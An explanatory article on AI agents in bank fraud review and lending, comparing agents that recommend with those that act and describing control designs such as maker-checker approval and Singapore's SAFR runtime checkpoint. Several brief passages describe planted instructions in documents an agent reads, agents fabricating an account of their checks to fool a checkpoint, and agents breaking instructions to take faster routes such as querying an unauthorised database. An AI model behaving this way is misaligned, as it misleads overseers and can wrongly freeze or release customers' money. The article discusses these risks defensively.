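# AI agents in fraud review and lending: recommending an action versus carrying it out

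## How fraud and lending decisions are made, and what an agent may be allowed to do

Banks and other lenders use AI agents to investigate suspected fraud and process loan applications. An AI agent is a system that plans steps towards a goal and uses software tools to take them. It runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write prose. In fraud work, an agent may gather a customer's recent payments, compare them with earlier ones and write up the case. In lending, it may check whether an applicant's payslips match the income on the form. Some agents are allowed only to recommend a step, such as freezing an account or refusing a loan, which takes effect only if a person decides on it or carries it out. Others are allowed to execute the step themselves in the institution's systems.

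The difference between recommending an action and carrying it out matters more at some points in a bank's process than at others, so an agent's authority should depend on where the bank uses it and what happens to the customer at that point. If an agent summarises a file badly, an analyst may lose only a few minutes. If it wrongly freezes an account, a customer may miss the rent, and if it wrongly releases a payment, the money may go to a thief and never be recovered.

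### From a suspicious payment to a frozen account

Suppose someone logs in to a customer's account late one evening and orders a transfer of $4,800 to a recipient the customer has never paid. Before the money leaves, the bank's fraud system compares the amount, hour, device and recipient with the customer's habits and with past frauds. Within a fraction of a second it returns a score, which does not yet affect the customer.

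The bank then compares the score with a cut-off, which is the first step that affects the payment. A payment that scores below the cut-off goes through. If the score is above it, the system either declines the payment or places a hold, which temporarily stops that one payment while someone looks into it. A hold is rarely practical for card payments in a shop because the merchant is waiting for an answer, so the card issuer's system has to approve or decline immediately.

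A suspicious payment may also open an alert, a case that the system flags for further examination. Some alerts concern money that has already moved. This is common in anti-money-laundering work, where the suspicious activity is often a pattern of transfers over weeks in which no single payment stands out. An analyst checks the account's history, the device and the recipient, and may call the customer. An agent can do much of this work. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and Banks*, an article in the payments trade press, describes an agent that assembles account histories, cross-references customer records, summarises the findings and recommends next steps before a person enters the case. Reading records does not affect the customer, but a slow investigation does if a payment is on hold.

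The investigation can end in several ways. The analyst may release the held payment, cancel it, or freeze the account, which blocks all use of it. A freeze affects the customer much more than a hold because it also stops payments that nobody suspects, such as rent, electricity bills and groceries. The analyst may also close the alert without acting. If the suspicion was right, this may end the bank's best chance of catching the fraud, and the customer bears the consequences without ever learning that there was a case. Where suspicion remains, the bank may have to report it to the authorities. In the United States, it files a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network and is not allowed to tell the customer. The report moves no money, but it can expose the customer to an official inquiry.

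Many alerts concern honest customers because legitimate payments far outnumber fraudulent ones. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, and a system flags 80% of fraudulent payments and 0.5% of legitimate ones, then out of a million payments it will flag 800 fraudulent and 4,995 legitimate ones. About six flags in seven are then false positives, meaning legitimate payments marked as suspect. A higher cut-off would flag fewer legitimate payments but let more fraud through. At these rates, an agent allowed to freeze accounts on a flag alone would mostly freeze those of innocent customers. Whether a freeze is justified therefore depends heavily on what the investigation adds to the score.

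### From a loan application to a payout

A loan application begins with a form and supporting documents, such as payslips, bank statements and proof of identity. The lender also orders credit data from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people borrow and repay. When a US lender requests a full credit report to decide on an application, the request itself can affect the applicant, because the bureau records it, other lenders can see it, and it may lower the applicant's credit score by a few points.

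Much of the work between a loan application and the decision is clerical. PYMNTS describes an agent that does this work: it collects missing documents, validates information, identifies inconsistencies, requests additional materials and prepares the file for final review. Most of these tasks do not change the applicant's position. But a request for more documents delays the loan, and an applicant who cannot find them or misses the message may drop out without anyone having refused the application.

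The lender then estimates, usually with a score, how likely the applicant is to repay, and decides whether to approve the loan, refuse it, or approve it on worse terms, such as a smaller sum or a higher interest rate. A US lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send an adverse action notice giving the reasons. This notice may be the applicant's only way to discover that the refusal rested on an error in the credit data. Finally, the lender pays out the loan. The borrower then owes the money and the lender may have trouble getting it back, so a mistaken approval can hurt both.

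Fraud decisions are often more urgent than lending decisions. Money sent in a fraudulent transfer may be out of reach within minutes, so a bank that waits for a person to come on shift may be too late to protect it. A loan application can often wait a few hours for a person to read it. The applicant may lose a house or a car to a faster buyer, but the delay seldom defeats the purpose of the review.

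### Rules, scoring models and agents

Banks used fixed rules and scoring models to automate parts of fraud review and lending long before they had agents. A fixed rule is an instruction written by a person, such as "decline any card payment above $2,000 from a country where the customer has never used the card." Anyone at the bank can read the rule, and it produces the same result every time, but a fraudster who works out the limit can avoid it by charging $1,999.

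A scoring model replaces the written condition with patterns from past cases. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge, explains that during training the model receives past transactions or applications with their known outcomes, and adjusts its internal parameters until it can reproduce those outcomes reliably. Such models range from logistic regression, which combines weighted factors into a probability, to neural networks with many layers. In fraud and credit work, they typically output a number, which has no effect until the bank attaches a rule to it. For example, the bank might decline cases that score above 900, send those between 700 and 900 to an analyst, and let the rest through.

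An agent starts from a goal, such as finding out whether the customer really ordered the payment. It breaks the goal into smaller tasks, chooses tools, checks the results and revises its plan. If it finds that the login came from a new device, it may then check for a recent password change. If the device is familiar, it might look into the recipient first. Nobody writes this sequence in advance, and a second run on the same case may take another route. An agent can also use a scoring model as a tool and work under fixed rules, so a bank that adopts agents can keep both.

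Machines have acted on customers' money for decades. The US company HNC Software released Falcon, a neural network that scores card payments for fraud, in 1992. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from US lenders, introduced automated underwriting systems in 1995. Card issuers routinely decline payments, and some online lenders approve small loans, without a person looking at the case. An objection to agents based only on the absence of a person would therefore also apply to much existing practice. Agents extend automation to work that rules and scores could not do, such as reading a letter from an employer or weighing a customer's explanation, but the steps they take are harder to predict.

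### Four levels of authority

The contrast between recommending and executing is a little too coarse to describe what banks can set up. Henry Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, distinguishes four levels: assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. Han, a researcher at Baylor University in Texas whose four studies concern whether an institution can later reconstruct what an agent did, applies the scale to several areas of finance. The entries for anti-money-laundering work and for credit are these:

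| Level | Anti-money-laundering work | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieve evidence | Retrieve credit data |
| Recommend | Recommend disposition (the outcome of the alert) | Recommend terms |
| Act with approval | Close or escalate | Issue approved terms |
| Act autonomously | Monitor and act | Approve, deny or price |

The $4,800 transfer illustrates each level. An agent that assists brings up the login records and earlier payments, and the analyst draws the conclusion. An agent that recommends also writes that the account should be frozen, because the device is new and someone changed the password ten minutes before the transfer. An analyst who agrees then opens the account system and places the freeze. An agent that acts on approval prepares the freeze order, and its software places the freeze when the analyst presses a button. An agent that acts autonomously freezes the account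 at 11.40 at night, and the analyst reads about it in the morning.

The model inside the agent can be the same in all four cases. Han gives the example of a credit agent. If the agent only summarises an applicant's file, a human reviewer still makes the lending decision. But if it has authority to deny the loan, the lender must later be able to explain and support what the agent did. Han concludes that the more authority an institution gives an agent, the more evidence it needs to keep.

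Recommending and acting with approval look the same to the customer, since in both cases a person decides before anything happens. But an agent that only recommends doesn't need the ability to change the account, and nothing happens if the analyst ignores it. An agent that acts with approval is connected to the account system, and only the approval step prevents it from carrying out its proposals unchecked. If that step fails, or someone switches it off to clear a backlog, the agent acts autonomously from then on.

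Assigning a whole agent to one level of authority is also misleading, because its authority can differ from one action to another. A loan agent may recommend loan terms and leave the decision to an underwriter, but send requests for missing payslips on its own. These requests can lead to an applicant losing the loan, so saying that the agent "only recommends" would leave out an important action.

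A further complication is that several agents may work in sequence. Han calls it a handoff when one agent's output becomes another agent's input, and notes that changing the arrangement of agents can change the financial action even when the underlying model stays the same. Suppose an investigating agent recommends a freeze, and its recommendation goes to a second agent that places freezes. The investigating agent has no power over the account by itself, but together the two agents carry out the freeze without any person making a decision, so a recommendation is a safeguard only if a person receives it.

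### Permissions and the maker-checker rule

An agent's authority depends on its permissions, meaning what the institution's systems allow it to read, change or trigger. The agent reaches those systems through tools, which are small programs that look up a balance, place a hold or send a letter. A tool presents credentials, much as an employee logs in, and the system checks whether they permit the requested action. If the credentials allow only reading, an order to freeze the account fails, whatever the agent's reasoning.

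The bank also gives the agent instructions in ordinary language, such as "recommend a freeze, but never place one". Language models follow such instructions most of the time. But the instruction is only part of the text the model processes, and the model can misapply it, or a fraudster can plant a contrary instruction in a document the agent has to read. For control purposes, an agent with a working freeze tool can therefore freeze accounts, even if it has been told not to. PYMNTS similarly argues that fraud prevention depends on controlling what agents may do as well as what they can access.

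However, an agent's permissions can change after a bank approves it. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, issued guidance on AI in October 2026. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the guidance warns that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts. If a bank approves an agent to summarise alerts and its engineers later connect it to the payment system for convenience, the bank has given the agent more authority, perhaps without meaning to.

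Banks have long restricted their employees in the same technical way. Under the maker-checker rule, one person prepares an action, such as a large outgoing transfer or a change to a customer's credit limit, and another person approves it. The software enforces this by preventing the login that created the transfer from also approving it. The rule guards against mistakes and means a dishonest employee needs an accomplice.

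Acting with approval is the same arrangement, with the agent as maker and a person as checker. It works only if the agent cannot obtain the checker's credentials. A bank could formally keep two parties by using a second agent as checker, but if both agents run on the same language model, they may well make the same mistake about the same document, and the rule would lose most of the independence that made it valuable. The software also cannot verify that a human checker has read the file, since it releases the transfer whether the checker clicks after two seconds or twenty minutes.

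The agents discussed so far belong to the bank, but customers have also begun to connect their own assistants, such as Meta's Muse, to their accounts. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab said in October 2026 that outside agents could not move customers' money, although authorised connections could still read balances. By contrast, under Wells Fargo's terms effective from 24 November, customers may use such agents at their own risk, according to the National Law Review. Schwab is developing a read-only connection, and IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that the limit would come from Schwab's permissions, not from the connection standard.

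### How common agents are in finance

The most widely quoted figures come from a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. In it, 52% of financial firms reported active adoption of agentic AI, the centre's term for systems that pursue a goal through autonomous sequences of steps. Of all the firms surveyed, 29% were running pilots and 23% had gone further, to what the survey calls scaling or transforming. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral (2026) wrongly gives the 23% as a share of adopters, which would mean that only about 12% of firms had got beyond pilots.

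The sample is a reason to treat the results with some caution. Of the 352 firms, 203 were fintechs (technology-based financial companies) and only 149 were traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. Many were small, with 37% having at most 50 employees. They answered between October 2025 and January 2026, so the share may well have risen since. Participation was voluntary, the firms assessed themselves, and the centre notes that those more engaged in AI may have been more likely to respond.

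Fintechs reported more adoption than traditional institutions, 57% against 45%, but almost all of the difference was in pilots. 25% of fintechs and 23% of traditional institutions had deployed agents more fully. A survey by Nvidia, which the Cambridge centre cites, found that 21% of financial institutions had put agents into production. Nvidia has an interest in a high number because it sells the hardware such systems run on, but the two results are close enough to suggest that somewhat more than a fifth of the kinds of firm that answer these surveys had agents in regular use by early 2026.

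A firm counts as an adopter of AI agents whether its agent drafts computer code or blocks a customer's card, so the number using agents to decide on loans or freeze accounts may be far lower than the number of adopters. When the Cambridge centre asked firms about AI of every kind, 79% were at the pilot stage or beyond in process automation, the most common use, compared with 57% in fraud detection and 54% in credit risk modelling. Much of the activity in those last two areas is likely to involve scoring models. The Financial Stability Board's consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) describes banks as moving quickly in operations and risk management, but more cautiously where AI would take part in core financial decisions in the front office, which deals with customers. It attributes the caution to the difficulty of explaining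 what the systems do and to the greater risk.

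## The case for agents that only recommend

A bank can let an agent do the reading and leave the decision to an employee. The case for this arrangement depends on who has to answer for a mistake and how much harm the mistake does before somebody corrects it. It doesn't require employees to make fewer mistakes than agents.

### Someone who can answer for the decision and change it

Better Markets, a US advocacy group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, raised the issue of accountability in its *Response to Consultation* on the Financial Stability Board's June draft. The group asks who is answerable when an autonomous system does harm that even its makers cannot fully explain. The draft already holds the institution responsible, but Better Markets also wants a named senior person to answer for every high-risk use of AI. That person could not pass the responsibility to a vendor,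 and would keep it even if the bank could not explain a particular decision.

This demand does not by itself require a person to approve each freeze or refusal, because a named executive could also answer for an agent that freezes accounts unaided, just as someone at a card issuer answers for automatic declines today. But Better Markets adds a "strong presumption against full autonomy" wherever an agent acts on customers' money or makes legally consequential decisions about consumers, so a bank would have to justify any exception. The argument for going further and having a person decide every case is that, while the executive can explain the bank's policy on freezes, only an analyst who read the file can say why the customer's explanation of a payment seemed implausible.

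Customers who want to contest a decision need such a person too. Suppose the $4,800 transfer in the earlier example was a genuine payment to a builder, made from the customer's new phone. If the employee who takes the customer's call can see only that the system froze the account, and can't lift the freeze, they can't act on the builder's invoice. An analyst with authority over the account can read the invoice and lift the freeze within minutes. Better Markets touches on this point with an insurance example, in which the policyholder, not the firm, bears the loss from a wrongly denied claim. Lending has the same imbalance. A lender rarely finds out that an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it may never discover the mistake unless the applicant can object.

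However, a bank could let an agent act first and let the customer appeal to a human afterwards. The right to contest a decision therefore supports having a human approve the agent's actions in advance mainly where an appeal would come too late to help.

### Separating the suspicion from the penalty

GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, which includes a working paper by its founder, Malka Sprung, extends the idea behind the maker-checker rule to agents. Sprung's central claim is that "proposal and authority must be different system roles." She distinguishes a recommendation from a determination, which is the institution's authorised decision that an action may proceed. An agent may conclude that an account looks compromised and recommend a freeze, but the freeze should follow only if someone or something outside the agent's model has determined that the bank may impose it.

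A separate decision-maker has a chance to catch an agent's mistake before it affects the customer. If the agent mistakes a builder's invoice for a forgery, the error affects its level of suspicion, its summary of the case and the response it chooses. An agent that can also impose a freeze will act on that error, whereas a separate decision-maker might open the invoice before approving the freeze.

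Sprung discloses that GOLDAi's prototype implements parts of the design she recommends and that she has a patent application pending on it, so her company would gain if banks adopted it. In her design, fixed rules can make the determination in many cases, and she considers people more effective at writing those rules than at checking outputs in real time. The separation of duties is therefore a reason to take the last step away from the agent, but not necessarily to give it to a person.

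Finally, a wrong recommendation does less harm than a wrong action, provided that somebody rejects it. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 freezes, of which 900 are justified. If it acts alone, it freezes the accounts of 100 honest customers. An analyst who rejects 80 of the unjustified proposals reduces that number to 20. But if the analyst also rejects 45 of the justified ones, 45 compromised accounts stay open to thieves. Having a person decide is worthwhile if avoiding the 80 wrongful freezes matters more than the 45 missed frauds, the analyst's time and whatever thieves take while the cases wait.

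### What an alert-triage agent would be allowed to do

The most detailed published description of a recommend-only agent for financial-crime work is in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026). Mike Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, and several of his co-authors work with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops tests for AI systems. The September working draft proposes a standard document for setting out what a deployed agent may do and under what conditions a bank claims it is reliable.

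Each profile covers how independently the agent works, the setting it works in, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls surround it. One of the paper's two examples is an agent that triages alerts, examining each one and suggesting what to do with it. It handles alerts about retail customers for two patterns: rapid movement of funds, and structuring, which means splitting up deposits to keep each below the size that triggers a report. The agent works through each alert from start to finish, but an analyst must approve the outcome.

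Hsu and colleagues also grade actions by how hard they are to undo. The table lists those grades beside the permissions in the triage example.

| Action | How hard to undo | Triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read case files and transactions | Nothing to undo | Allowed |
| Draft the written account of the case | Fully reversible | Allowed |
| Recommend an outcome | Fully reversible | Allowed |
| Close a case | Semi-reversible | Prohibited |
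| Freeze an account | Partially reversible (the grade for holds and card blocks) | Prohibited |
| Notify a customer or contact a third party | Hard to reverse | Prohibited |
| File a report with the authorities | Irreversible, with legal effect | Prohibited |

An action is prohibited if it can't be fully reversed, and allowed otherwise. Closing a case is prohibited even though it doesn't affect the customer's account, presumably because nobody may look at a wrongly closed case again. The ban on contacting customers also prevents careless messages that could reveal that the bank is preparing a suspicious activity report.

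The grading also implies that what an agent is permitted to do can matter more than whether a person approves it. Based on the agents' actions alone, Hsu and colleagues rate an agent that reads records with full autonomy as lower risk than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

### How a bank would show that the agent is reliable

To receive a profile, the triage agent would have to meet certain conditions, whatever its average performance. It must not invent facts in its written account of a case, which the paper treats as the hard safety condition for this work. It must handle customer data properly. It must recognise when an alert falls outside its assigned field, such as one involving terrorist financing or sanctions evasion, though the example gives no required success rate. It must not attempt a prohibited outcome, filing or customer contact. An attempt counts as a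 failure even if the bank's systems block it, which makes sense because the block might one day be missing.

The evidence behind a profile can come at three levels. At the lowest, the bank compiles its own documents and settings without running any tests. Even this can expose a problem, such as credentials that let an agent write when the policy allows it only to read. At the middle level, the bank tests the agent in its own environment on scenarios including routine alerts, cases just outside the agent's field, missing data, and documents with hidden instructions planted in them. It repeats the tests to see whether the results are consistent. At the highest level, a qualified outside assessor runs the same tests and signs the result.

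The part of the profile with the weakest evidence sets the overall level. For example, if an outside assessor has verified the agent's permissions but only the bank has tested whether its analysts really review the cases, the whole profile stays at the middle level. The profile expires after a month, or sooner if the bank materially changes the model, the tools, the controls or the kinds of alert the agent handles.

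The triage profile is a proposal. Hsu and colleagues report no test results for it and no bank that has used it, and they describe compiling profiles for real deployments as the next step. The profile is also narrower than the word "reliable" suggests, because it doesn't cover fairness or compliance with consumer law. An agent could meet every condition and still recommend scrutinizing some groups of customers more closely than their conduct warrants.

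### Banks that leave the decision to staff

Several large banks run agents that stop short of the final step, though what they leave to people varies considerably. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank) uses one to write fraud rules. According to the bank's April announcement (CommBank, 2026), the agent looks for new patterns in payments data, assesses how serious they are and proposes rules to intercept them. The bank's fraud analytics team reviews and approves each new rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped develop or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules.

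CommBank also reports that fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year from a year earlier. It says its fraud detection technology "played a role", but doesn't specifically credit the agent. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* attributes the fall partly to the agent, and GOLDAi cites the case as evidence that a bank can separate proposals from decisions and still improve its results. CommBank's figures don't establish either claim. IT Brief Australia notes that the bank did not disclose whether the agent had measurably changed scam losses or false positives.

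CommBank's analysts approve rules, which then run without them. The bank processes more than 20 million payments on an average day, so a rule that wrongly stopped one payment in 10,000 would stop more than 2,000 a day without an analyst reviewing them first. Requiring approval makes a person accountable for each rule and prevents the agent from putting rules into force on its own. It does less for a customer whose card is wrongly declined at the till. In CommBank's *The AI future Australia chooses to build* (2026), the bank says that its use of AI should bring customers "support backed by human judgement". That customer would have to get such support afterwards, from an employee with the power to let the payment through.

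*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat agent that the British bank NatWest built for customers who report fraud, a scam or a disputed payment. The agent asks questions, summarises the facts and classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive, so that the case reaches the right specialist team. A second agent watches for customers who seem vulnerable or want to stop, and directs them to another channel, such as a phone line to specialists. The paper does not describe either agent as able to block a card, refund a payment or settle a claim.

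The researchers tested the agent on about 3,000 cases, using simulated customers built from transcripts of past phone calls. With GPT-5, the best of the five language models they tried, classification accuracy was 30.6% higher than with the bank's old phone menu. When the bank's own experts played the customer, the average gain was 16%. Both figures are relative to the old menu. The paper does not give the share of cases the agent classified correctly, so readers can't tell how many people it would send to the wrong team. The paper calls the agent "deployed" but also refers to its readiness for deployment, and none of the reported gains was measured with live customers.

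The NatWest agent also shows that routing is an action, since its classification takes effect without an employee's approval. Hsu and colleagues class both routing and recommending as fully reversible. A bank can move a case to another queue, but a customer whose savings are leaving the account can't recover the hour the case spent in the wrong one.

In lending, DBS, the largest bank in Southeast Asia, uses agents to prepare credit memos, the documents it bases loans to large and mid-sized companies on. Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own* describes a chain of roughly 70 to 80 agents that draw on annual reports, news, internal notes and analysis of competitors. Before the draft is ready for approval, the relationship manager, who looks after the client, questions the system through a chat window and asks for the evidence behind its conclusions. The credit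 manager can then review the memo and make the final decision, according to The Business Times' *CEO Tan Shu Shan on how agentic AI is transforming the bank*.

After a pilot with 150 employees, DBS extended the system in August to about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. Memos can take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, according to The Asian Banker's *DBS deploys agentic AI in corporate credit*, and DBS aims to cut the work by at least 30%. A 30% cut would free about 12% of the working week for a manager who spends 40% of it on memos. These borrowers are companies that can call their banker, so little can be inferred from this example about how a refused applicant for a car loan would fare.

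DBS has a different reason from Better Markets and GOLDAi for withholding autonomy. Its chief data and transformation officer, Nimish Panchmatia, told Computer Weekly that agents' capabilities are advancing about five times as fast as the means to control them, and that "we need to close this gap before we allow autonomy." He worries that an agent will take the easiest path to its goal even if that breaks an instruction, for example by querying a second database because it gives a faster answer. He said such cases had occurred elsewhere in the industry but not at DBS. On this view, a bank could let agents carry out actions once it had better controls.

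### If staff accept nearly every recommendation

The main objection is that analysts may approve whatever the agent proposes. In that case the agent makes the decision in practice, and putting an analyst's name on the file only shifts the blame to the analyst. The EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to credit scores in its SCHUFA judgment.

Defenders of human approval largely accept this objection. Sprung writes that a person who approves by reflex, or lacks the time or context to judge, is not an independent check. Hsu and colleagues would reclassify an agent on their scale as more autonomous than its settings suggest if the approval log showed that reviewers were approving proposals without properly examining them. They also cite research in which people supervising a competent automated system became slow and disengaged.

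A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that this has happened, though. If an agent is right in 98 cases out of 100, a careful analyst will accept about 98 of its recommendations and a careless one will accept all 100, so it is hard to tell them apart from the totals. Hsu and colleagues therefore suggest also recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit a proposal. They also suggest that the bank occasionally insert a proposal with an important error, and block it from taking effect if the reviewer approves it. The share of these planted errors that reviewers catch is a much better measure of whether they are deciding anything. But Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet settled which patterns in a log indicate careful review, or whether performance on planted errors predicts how reviewers handle unusual real cases.

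For the approval to be a real check, the analyst first needs some evidence that doesn't come from the agent. If the agent's summary says an invoice is forged, the analyst can check whether the recommendation follows from the summary, but has to open the invoice to find out whether the summary is true. DBS's managers have a similar problem when they ask the system to justify its conclusions, because it may leave the same debt out of both the memo and its answer. They have to check the client's accounts to catch such an omission.

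Analysts also need the power to refuse and enough time to use it. If a bank sets a quota of cases per hour, or treats each disagreement with the agent as an error to explain, analysts will go along with the agent. Hsu and colleagues want protections for staff because managers could use approval logs and planted errors to punish reviewers. Time is the more expensive requirement. If an agent produces 600 recommendations a day and a proper check takes ten minutes, the bank needs 100 hours of analysts' work every day, or more than twelve people on eight-hour shifts. The agent saves analysts the work of assembling the files, but the more carefully they check its work against the original records, the less time it saves them overall.

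## The case for agents that act within limits checked before each action

A large bank has far more suspicious payments than its staff could review carefully. Suppose a bank handles 20 million payments a day, about as many as CommBank, and its fraud system flags 5,795 in every million, the rate in the earlier example. The bank would then have 115,900 flagged payments a day. Checking each for ten minutes would take more than 19,000 hours, or about 2,400 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Supporters of agents that act conclude that a bank should let agents carry out the less harmful steps alone and keep human approval for actions whose risk justifies the wait.

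### Why approve some actions and not others

An article on the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) makes a sweeping version of this argument. It calls supervising AI one decision at a time "a comforting fiction", because AI systems now make millions of decisions per second in fraud detection and other fields. For a bank, the important number is how many cases require somebody to choose between a hold, a freeze and letting the money go, not how many decisions AI makes per second. Even 20 million payments a day is only about 230 a second, and banks have never asked staff to approve each fraud score.

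Suppose the agent investigates all 115,900 flags and can let a payment through or place a short hold by itself, but needs an analyst's approval for a freeze. If it proposes a freeze in 2% of cases, analysts receive 2,318 cases a day. At twenty minutes a case, the bank needs fewer than 100 analysts, and they have time to check the original records before deciding. Asking analysts to approve fewer actions could therefore make their review of each one more thorough.

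Hiring more analysts doesn't solve the separate problem of speed. An analyst who needs ten minutes to read a file may be too late to stop a theft, even with no other cases waiting. Loans are seldom that urgent, so the case for letting agents act on them rests mostly on the lender's costs and the applicant's convenience.

An agent's advantage over a fixed rule is that it can investigate a payment before deciding whether to hold it. A fixed rule could handle as many payments just as quickly, but it would hold every one that scores above the cut-off. About six flags in seven were false positives in the earlier example, so an agent that recognises a genuine payment to a builder can let it through before the customer notices anything. But a wrongful release is harder to undo than a wrongful hold. A bank might therefore let an agent place holds without approval but require approval before it releases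 large payments. This would send more cases to the analysts than the 2% above.

This approach sets limits for each action rather than one level of authority for the whole agent. The SC Media commentary *The API was built for applications* describes a simple version, a framework from the AI company Anthropic in which each action is always allowed, needs approval or is blocked. *The Agent Is the Easy Part*, a report by the consultancy BCG, describes a boundary that sets the agent's mandate, permissions and stopping conditions without dictating every step. Albu, writing in the payments publication The Paypers, gives an example from money-laundering investigations, in which an agent handles most cases alone and passes complex or ambiguous ones to an analyst.

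### How SAFR checks an action before it happens

The most developed public proposal of this kind for finance is "Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime" (SAFR). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, published it with industry on 3 July 2026. "Runtime" means while software is operating, rather than while engineers are designing or testing it. The 22-page white paper has eight industry co-authors, including HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa, according to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026).

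The white paper starts from the argument about volume and speed, and calls human oversight of every action "operationally impossible" in a passage that the software company Akka quotes on its website. According to Boksic, the paper identifies three gaps in existing controls. Banks test models before deploying them and audit actions afterwards, but no control operates at the moment of action. When a system passes a case to a person, it often sends only an email or a dashboard alert, with no deadline or audit record. And each institution has built its own safeguards, which don't work with those of other institutions.

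SAFR's answer is a checkpoint between the agent's decision and the system that would carry it out. Suppose the fraud agent decides to hold the $4,800 transfer from the earlier example. Before the hold takes effect, the agent's request goes through these steps:

1. The agent's request arrives in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. For the transfer, it would name the hold and its length, and list the records the agent consulted, such as the login from a new device.

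2. The software checks the agent's identity. It compares the request with a registry of agents that the bank has recognised, and does so before it considers anything else. An unregistered agent gets no further, however good its evidence.

3. The software retrieves the relevant limits from the controls repository. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes this as the institution's configurable rulebook, which draws on its own policies, regulation, product rules and instructions from users. Some controls have exact answers, such as whether the payment is below $10,000. Others require an estimate, such as whether the evidence is good enough.

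4. The disposition engine, the part of the software that decides what happens to the request, picks one of four outcomes. It can auto-execute the action, observe it (let it proceed but flag it for monitoring), escalate it to a person, or deny it. Boksic lists five factors that set the outcome: how reversible the action is, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is.

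5. The audit log records the envelope, the agent's mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time each stage took. The software can add entries but not rewrite old ones, and the design makes tampering detectable. This applies to denied requests as well as to those that go ahead.

*MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper*, a commentary by the consultancy Charltons Quantum, compares the checkpoint to approval by a second person, with code in that person's place. The comparison fits when the bank is checking whether the agent may place a hold, but less well when it is checking whether the customer really ordered the transfer. A second person can phone the customer, while the checkpoint mostly examines the evidence the agent submitted. An agent that mistakes a genuine invoice for a forgery can therefore place a wrongful hold that satisfies every limit.

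The evidence may also be false. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that an attacker could plant hidden instructions to make an agent submit a consistent but invented account of its checks. He proposes comparing the agent's account with an independent record of its calls to other systems. His employer, Treblle, sells software that keeps such records, but the proposal makes sense regardless. If the agent claims to have looked up the recipient and the bank's systems show no such query, the checkpoint can refuse the request. But the comparison won't reveal whether a document the agent opened was forged.

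### Built into the agent, or placed around it

A bank can install SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. It can build the framework into the agent, so that the agent produces the governance record before each proposed action. Or it can put a gateway around an existing agent to intercept the requests it sends to other systems through application programming interfaces (APIs).

Building the check into the agent should give the bank more information about the reasons for a proposed action, but it requires software the bank can change. A gateway can block a call without changing the agent, so it suits an agent bought from a vendor. It may provide less information about the reasons, because a call to the account system might contain little more than an account number and the word "freeze".

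In either case, the checkpoint works only if the agent can't bypass it, so the bank should give the credentials for freezing accounts to the checkpoint, not the agent. Boksic's figures suggest this may take a lot of work. By Treblle's count, 47% of APIs process requests without any authentication, and 17% of the connection points it tracked were live but had no legitimate traffic. Those figures come from the company's own data across industries and aren't specific to banks.

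ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, reports in *The AI Intervention Layer* that most companies' AI deployments can log what has happened but can't stop an action before it happens. Some of the components needed exist in other security products, but most organisations haven't yet worked out how to combine them into a working check.

### The four outcomes in a fraud case

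Under SAFR, each institution sets its own limits. Suppose a bank lets its fraud agent read accounts and place holds of up to 12 hours, requires approval for a freeze, and forbids the agent to close accounts. At 11.40 at night, the agent is investigating the $4,800 transfer.

| What the agent requests | Outcome | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Read the account's history | Auto-execute | The agent gets the records immediately |
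| Hold the transfer for 12 hours | Observe | The hold starts, and the software flags it for monitoring |
| Freeze the account | Escalate | The account stays open unless an analyst approves the freeze |
| Close the account | Deny | The request fails, and the log records the attempt |

A bank can let a fraud-review agent read a customer's history freely because reading it changes nothing for the customer. The agent can also place a hold on a suspicious transfer, since one mistaken hold does limited harm, but the bank monitors the holds because a run of mistakes may show that the agent is misreading something. A person decides whether to freeze the account, because a freeze stops the customer's rent payment along with the suspicious transfer. The agent may not close the account, because closing it could leave the customer without a bank and isn't necessary to stop a theft.

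The length of the hold should depend on when analysts work. If they arrive at eight in the morning, a 12-hour hold keeps the $4,800 in place until they can consider the freeze. A two-hour hold would end at 1:40 a.m., so the bank would have to decide in advance whether the payment then goes through. The account stays open during the hold, so if the thief tries another transfer at midnight, the agent has to catch it separately. Escalation protects the customer only if a person can respond in time, or if the agent is permitted to take a step that protects the money until someone does.

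The same kind of action can also lead to different outcomes. The agent may hold a $4,800 transfer without approval, but a hold on a company's $300,000 payroll could leave dozens of employees unpaid. The bank might require approval for the payroll hold because of the amount and the effect on customers. A rule that allowed all holds would let the agent place either one without approval.

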